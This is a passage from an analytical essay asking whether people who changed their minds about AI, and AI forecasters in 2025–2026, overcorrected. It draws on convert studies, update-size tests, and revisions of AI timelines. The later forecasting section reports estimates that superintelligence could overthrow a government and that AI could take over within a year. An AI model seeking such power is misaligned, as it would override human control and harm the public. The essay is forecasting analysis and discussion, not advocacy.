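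Even these small differences don't show that converting makes people more devout. People who care about religion have more reason to change churches than people who don't, who can keep the label they grew up with. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 churchgoers care a lot about religion, and that 15% of them change churches, compared with 10% of the other 400. Of the 130 converts, 90 (69%) would care a lot, compared with 59% of those who stayed. The gap in this invented example is larger than Pew's, though nobody in it became more or less devout.

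Newer figures on Catholics are similarly hard to interpret. According to Axios' *Vance gives Catholic converts a bigger stage* (2026), Pew found that 38% of converts attend Mass weekly, compared with 28% of people raised Catholic. About half of the converts gave a Catholic spouse or partner, or the wish to marry in the Church, as a reason for joining, which doesn't suggest zeal. But National Catholic Register's *Pew Profiles U.S. Adult Catholic Convert Population* reports that one in four married Catholics has a non-Catholic spouse. Marrying a Catholic doesn't require converting, so the spouses who do convert may well have already been more interested.

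Beider (2021), in *The Zeal of the Convert Revisited*, used Pew's 2014 survey to compare converts with lifelong members of the same religious tradition, and found that converts tended to be less committed. This conflicts with Pew's earlier analysis, in which converts to Methodism, for example, scored higher than lifelong Methodists on all six measures. Beider did find more zeal among converts who had grown up in strict denominations. She concludes that people keep some religious habits from childhood and combine them with new ones.

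That is close to what Deutscher said about the party. If the same thing happens in politics, ex-Communists were fierce because a strict organization had trained them to be, and people who changed their minds about something milder would be less fierce. Snook, in *Zeal of the Convert*, found that among American Muslims, converts' religiousness had a simpler structure than that of other Muslims, but their beliefs matched their practices less closely, which isn't how people usually imagine a zealot.

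Pew's definition also leaves out people who gave up religion altogether. These former believers most resemble Communists who left the party, but the surveys of converts don't measure how zealous they are. To measure the effect of converting, researchers would have to question the same people before and after. Forecasters who record their probabilities make that kind of comparison possible for beliefs about AI.

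### How far the likeness to AI goes

Yoshua Bengio, as chair of the International AI Safety Report, has taken on the largest new public role of any of the AI converts. But readers can judge the report without knowing what he used to think, whereas Chambers's importance came entirely from his past. Most of the others are closer to Arendt's former Communists. Kenton Varda explained in his notes that Claude had surprised him, Max Woolf kept publishing software, and Litt still expects to do his best mathematics.

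Scott Aaronson shows the clearest impatience with former allies when he complains about skeptics who keep raising their demands. He also fits the first stage of Deutscher's story, in which the heretic leaves the party in the name of communism, because he breaks with today's skeptics in the name of skepticism. But he hasn't reached the second stage, because he still defends asking for evidence. Ezra Klein and Matt Shumer were also impatient with doubters, but neither had shown that he used to be one, so they weren't criticizing former allies.

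Converts reject their old view entirely less often than the word "convert" suggests. George Hotz called one of his arguments dumb and kept most of his other beliefs. Douglas Hofstadter said in 2023 that his core beliefs had collapsed, but two years later he was again telling people that chatbots' words were empty.

Hofstadter is a better example of someone keeping an old style of thought, since he didn't use controlled tests before or after he changed his mind. Alexey Guzey likewise kept judging ChatGPT by a few striking answers. Neither of them learned this habit from a political party, and many people who have never changed their minds about AI have it too.

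Converts from AI skepticism have much less to be bitter about than Koestler did, and no strict training to carry into their new views. Unlike Communists, AI skeptics had no membership cards, party line or secret police, and most of them had never agreed on what they were skeptical about. Varda risked some teasing when he admitted that Claude's code was good.

The AI convert also has less to reveal. Koestler's years in the party gave him inside knowledge of what people were arguing about, but years of doubting AI don't give anyone inside knowledge of AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio do have such knowledge, but they got it by building neural networks, and neither has stopped believing that those work.

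## Forecasters who changed their minds: does the evidence show overcorrection?

Isaac Deutscher accused former Communists of swinging from one extreme to the other, but nobody could measure the swing because the converts hadn't written down how sure they were before or after. Some AI forecasters publish probabilities and revise them every few months. Probability theory limits how much a reasonable person's forecasts should move, so these records can show overcorrection.

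### Changes of mind that people can see coming

A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance, and a new model is coming out next month. They think it is equally likely to impress them, which would raise their estimate to 60%, or to disappoint them, which would lower it to 10%. The average of 60% and 10% is 35%, so they should raise their estimate to 35% now instead of waiting for the release.

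The rule allows large changes. This person's forecast will move 25 points next month, from 35% to either 10% or 60%, but they can't know in advance which.

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, an essay from May 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how people break this rule. When a company releases a model like GPT-4, many people who weren't worried about AI causing a catastrophe try it and become much more worried. That makes sense if the model is better than they expected. But some of them had expected AI to get this good, and the danger only felt real once they could see the model. Carlsmith uses himself as an example. He advises thinking about how worried you will be when very advanced AI is in front of you, and letting that affect how worried you are now.

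Yoshua Bengio, who felt no urgency until ChatGPT, also changed his mind. People like him haven't overcorrected. If anything, they changed their minds too late, because they learned little from the encounter that they couldn't have worked out beforehand. Their delay is partly excusable, since people rarely imagine a new technology accurately and can learn new details by using it.

### Measuring the swings

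The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned the rule into a test in a 2021 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. The test compares how much a forecast moves with how much the forecaster's uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current probability. It is highest, at 0.25, when *p* is 50%, and falls to zero when the forecaster is certain either way. On average, a rational forecaster's movement equals the fall in their uncertainty.

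For the person at 35%, a 25-point change is a movement of 0.25², or 0.0625. Their uncertainty starts at 0.35 × 0.65, or 0.2275. Next month it will be 0.24 if they are at 60% and 0.09 if they are at 10%, which averages 0.165, so the expected fall is also 0.0625. Expected movement and the expected fall in uncertainty are always equal for a rational forecaster, because next month's probability, *q*, averages out to today's probability, *p*. Both then equal the average of *q*² minus *p*².

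Because no uncertainty is left once the question is settled, a rational forecaster who starts at *p* should expect a total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, of *p*(1 − *p*) by then, and less if they stop earlier. A hypothetical forecaster might go from 20% to 80%, down to 30%, back up to 80% and down to 30% again. The squared changes are 0.36, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 1.11, while the expected total starting from 20% is at most 0.16.

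A forecaster can exceed the limit by chance if the news keeps reversing. But movement can't be negative, so if it averages 0.16 or less, it can reach 1.11 no more than about one time in seven. Someone who swings this much on question after question is almost certainly overreacting.

Random errors in reported probabilities can also look like overreaction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to language models, warns that such errors can make even a rational agent fail. But they would have to be large to matter much here. If each of the invented forecaster's numbers were typically off by 10 points, four revisions would add only about 0.08.

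*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in experiments and in betting and financial markets. It argues that people usually know which way a piece of evidence points but not how far it should move them, so they move by a middling amount. Bettors who do this overreact early in a ball game, when each play reveals little about who will win, and underreact near the end, when each play reveals a lot.

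One striking answer from a chatbot is weak evidence, and several years of steady improvement on many tests is much stronger. If Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler are right, people will tend to overreact to the answer and underreact to the trend.

### Alexey Guzey's reversals

In 2024, Guzey planned an essay called "why i no longer believe in AGI", then remembered that he had changed his mind about AGI "like 5 times" and wrote *How my views on AI changed every year 2017-2024* instead. The next year, he announced that he believed in AGI "again".

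In 2017, after watching a machine learning lecture course, Guzey decided that AGI was decades away. Two years later, AI victories in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II made him more hopeful, until a video persuaded him that the StarCraft program won through superhuman speed and didn't understand strategy. It sometimes attacked rocks, apparently because the human players it had learned from had clicked on them by accident. In November 2022 he cried when he tried an early version of GPT-4, and he was convinced that GPT-5 would be AGI. By August 2023 he thought AGI was just "an incredibly good meme". In 2024 he was calling language models "verbally fluent databases", but in April 2025 he believed in AGI again.

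His belief went from low to high, back to low and up again, much like the invented forecaster's. He gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate the movement in his beliefs. He is also an unusual case, because someone who had changed their mind only once would have had no reason to write such a list. But overreaction is the most likely explanation, given what set off the swings. For example, he spent a few weeks at OpenAI in 2023 trying and failing to make ChatGPT persist when a task went wrong, and concluded from this that language models had absolutely no idea what people were asking of them.

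Guzey reacted much less to a more careful test. In the fall of 2022, he and Jacob Buckman, an AI researcher, wanted to know whether a neural network trained to imitate chess players rated 1000, 1100 and 1200 could play like someone rated 1300. Guzey predicted that it could and Buckman that it couldn't. Guzey dropped out after friends convinced him that such research was immoral. Buckman finished the experiment and was right. Guzey writes that he "just dismissed this result". The result was narrow, but it could have counted against either of them because they had predicted opposite outcomes. Few of the things that changed Guzey's mind were tests of this kind.

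He also avoided evidence against whatever he believed at the time. In 2020 a video persuaded him that GPT-3 only stored and recombined its training data. After he came to believe in AGI in 2022, he kept thinking of watching it again but felt anxious that he might be wrong. He rewatched it only in late 2023, when he no longer believed, and in 2024 he read only news against AGI. People who do this underreact to evidence for months and then change their minds all at once. He changed his mind again in 2025, partly because he had a girlfriend who used ChatGPT for about 12 hours a day, which is good evidence that it was useful to her but not that it understood anything.

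In December 2022 Guzey wrote a document of predictions, including that the world would be unrecognizable by 2031 and that he would use GPT-4 for at least half an hour a day. By mid-2024 his typical use was zero minutes. He also wrote that he hoped to open the document a year later and think, "how could I possibly write this". This was only a hope, but if he had seriously expected to find his predictions absurd, he should have made them less extreme before he sealed the document.

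His latest view may still be right, since someone who keeps going back and forth will be right some of the time. But his newest change of mind isn't much of a guide to AI, and he himself lists several reasons to discount his views.

### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

AI forecasters as a group also went back and forth. According to Wiblin, short timelines became widespread in the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released o1 and o3, its first models to reason through a problem before answering. In the second half of the year, forecasts moved to later dates than people had given before those models existed. In 2026, they moved to earlier dates again.

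Some of this was reasonable. In August, Greenblatt (2025) explained in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps enough for models to do eight-hour software tasks half the time, but it hadn't happened. The length of task that models could do, as METR measures it, was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. Progress had sped up, but Greenblatt could rule out the fastest possibility, so he had a reason to expect AGI later than he had at the start of the year. This doesn't explain why other people ended up with later dates than they had before reasoning models, which looks more like overreaction.

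The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has published more numerical forecasts than almost anyone. Its *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described how AI might take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. Many readers took this as a prediction. A later note explained that 2027 was only the most likely single year, and that the forecasters' medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of happening, were somewhat later. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably come later.

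This confusion made the project's next revision look bigger than it was. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* put the new date for superintelligence near 2034. But the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had mistaken the default forecast on its website, which used the medians of another member, Eli Lifland, for Kokotajlo's. Some of the apparent seven-year shift came from comparing one person's most likely year with another's median.

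The group's forecasts then moved closer. They concern different milestones, so the table gives each one.

| Date | Forecast or assessment |
|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" is late 2029 |
| February 2026 | AI progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario (75% after a check in July) |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is mid-2028 |
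| August 2026 | Timelines slightly shorter; Kokotajlo gives a "superhuman AI researcher" a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and give AI that can automate all white-collar work a 35–65% chance before 2028 |

An automated coder is an AI so good at software that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI so good at research that the company would rather rely entirely on AI than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without it.

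The February figure is from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Two months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons for moving the dates closer, including new data on how quickly the tasks models could complete were getting longer. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he reduced the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to manage, from three years of a person's work to one. In August, less than three months before the big revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that the three forecasters' timelines had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.

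In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues then calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the boldest of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

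### Was November an overcorrection?

The size of the revision doesn't show that it was an overcorrection. Suppose Kokotajlo raised his probability of a superhuman researcher before 2029 from 50% to 80% (the 80% is invented). His movement, measured as the square of the change, would be 0.09. A forecaster who starts at 50% can expect total movement of 0.25 by the time the question is settled, much more than this revision.

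His revisions during 2026 also all went the same way. A forecaster who keeps revising in one direction is usually correcting too little each time, rather than overcorrecting. But with only three revisions, this would happen by chance one time in four.

The quality of the evidence is the better reason to worry. METR's researchers had unusual access to Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Forecasters outside the company therefore have to rely on METR's judgment.

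Lifland and colleagues' use of METR's estimate is also open to question. They took the model that had nearly ruled out the present speedup, kept only the simulated futures that matched that speedup, and got a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. But the model was badly wrong about November, and they say they don't yet know why, so its February date is weak evidence. Their simpler methods, which mostly extend recent trends, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. One of these relies on workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up. METR's 2025 trial found that such reports can be badly wrong, and Lifland and colleagues accept that the ones they used may be too optimistic.

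Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction, but worries that some of them are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He puts the chance of a superhuman researcher that year at somewhat below 50%. His main complaint, though, is that they were late. "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" he asks. Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying that their work was speeding up, so by Carlsmith's rule, anyone who expected METR to confirm it should have moved months earlier. Lifland and colleagues could point to their 4% estimate as evidence that they didn't expect it. In that case, their mistake was the estimate itself, and they were right to change their minds in November.

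Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, made the most alarming forecast that month. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that on the current path there was a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. He put the chance that AI would take over in that time at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). So he seems to think that if such a superintelligence existed, there would be about a 30% chance of it quickly taking over. In October 2023 he had told the same podcast that there was a 15% chance by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040, of AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures all of a star's energy. Overthrowing a government is presumably easier than that, so the forecasts aren't directly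 comparable, but he has clearly moved a long way. His forecast isn't an advertisement for AI companies, since he thinks they should stop improving their algorithms until they can keep their research secret.

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, also changed his forecast. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI could learn on the job as easily as a person. He now expects superintelligence by 2030, a greater achievement at an earlier date. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied to a commenter who said anyone with a "real job" could see AI wasn't that good. He answered that for a year and a half he had been one of the main people arguing that the models' poor learning held them back. He was using his past skepticism to defend his new belief, as Lamont would expect. But he hasn't dropped the old argument, and still says it is "totally wrong" to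 think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

On November 19, Croxton (2026) told readers of Defense One in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. As with Ezra Klein's visitors, the experts' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had not all reached this view separately. Mowshowitz describes the AI Futures Project and Christiano as both responding to METR, and Patel had just interviewed Christiano for more than an hour and a half.

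### Nearly everyone expected slower progress

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared AI forecasts from the previous year and a half with what happened and found that most were too low (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). If people who write about AI habitually overreacted to exciting news, we would expect their forecasts to have been too high.

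| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI can do 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
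| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than most people's. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. Experts on AI did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. *AI 2027* also overestimated the pace, but Todd thinks it was among the most accurate forecasts.

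This is good evidence that forecasters in general did not overcorrect. It is weaker evidence about converts, because Todd doesn't compare people who changed their minds with people who didn't. It also can't show whether the forecasts of November 2026 went too far, since they came after his article.

The table also contains less independent evidence than it seems to, because most of the misses may come from one mistake that many people shared. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. That is sensible under such uncertainty, but if the faster trend continues, everyone who did this will have forecast too low on every test.

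Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made a similar compromise. In mid-January 2026, the best model could do five-hour software tasks about half the time, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24, to allow for faster progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that a new model had reached about 12 hours by early March. That estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, and it was still below her year-end forecast, but she already thought she had been much too cautious. The "again" in her title is worrying because, although one low forecast can be bad luck, a forecaster who repeatedly guesses too low should start to allow for that error.

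Todd made another mistake that is easy to correct. He hadn't fully appreciated that when a test score grows by a steady multiple, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. People who see only a two-point gain will think little is happening. Todd says he had fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were better after that. He may even have overcorrected slightly on revenue, which he expected to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

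Most of these measures track AI's performance on tests or its revenue. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

Tests can also exaggerate how well AI does at ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's tests with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs inside those companies. The estimates of how long a task AI can complete 80% of the time were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Where the tests suggested that AI could do a job that takes a person 33 hours, OpenAI's data suggested about one hour. Forecasts based on *AI 2027* were more than 100 times too long for both companies. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. People who predicted the test scores well may therefore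 still be badly wrong about how AI will perform at ordinary work.

### Dan Williams's limited skepticism

Williams defends a skepticism that accounts for all this. He divides what he calls the "superintelligence perspective" into three claims. The first is that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, which will greatly speed up progress. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far better than any person at almost every mental task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, unlike electricity, which took decades.

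Williams accepts much of what believers claim about AI's direction but doubts their claims about its speed and scale. He expects AI to improve itself more slowly than they think, to have more uneven abilities, and to change the world more gradually. He has no patience for skeptics who call the models fancy autocomplete or deny abilities the models plainly have.

One of Williams's reasons is that changes this large and fast hardly ever happen, so people should start by thinking them very unlikely and ask for strong evidence. That is sound, but it doesn't establish how unlikely they are, and a low starting point has misled careful people before. Williams mentions a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it achieved in July 2025.

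The rule about future beliefs can help a skeptic choose a probability. Suppose someone gives superintelligence by 2030 a 10% chance, but says they would go to 50% if AI progress kept speeding up for another year, which they think is 40% likely. Their current estimate should then be at least 20%, because 40% of 50% is 20%, even if they would drop to zero in every other case. Skeptics can do this calculation only if they can say what would change their minds.

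Williams admits that none of the skeptical arguments he knows is decisive, so the believers might be right. He thinks societies should give that possibility a lot of weight when deciding what to do.

A debate later in November shows how small the remaining disagreement can be. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, one of the better-known skeptics of a sudden takeoff. Erdil gave a 20% chance that AI improving itself would, before 2029, produce systems more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Both thought the situation was serious enough to need a plan, whichever number was right.

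Even the outcome won't settle which of them judged the evidence better. If no such AI exists by 2029, Erdil will have given that result 80% and Kokotajlo a little under 50%, so it would favor Erdil by a likelihood ratio of not much more than 1.6. Their forecasts for 2027 are further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, the online video game store, and robots that can fold laundry about as fast as a person. Erdil thinks full automation of work will most likely come around 2040 or later.

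By the end of 2026, people who had said that AI would keep improving and start to speed up its own development were right about the direction. Most forecasters had expected slower progress than occurred, and the boldest had expected slightly faster. There is much less evidence about the consequences, because output and employment have hardly changed, and proofs and test scores are weak evidence of how quickly hospitals and law firms will reorganize. Someone who used to think AI was a fad and now expects it to matter a great deal has not overcorrected, but becoming certain of superintelligence in 2027 goes beyond the evidence and beyond what Kokotajlo and Christiano say. People can still prepare without being certain, and a government that would act on Kokotajlo's 50% has most of the same reasons to act on Erdil's 20%.
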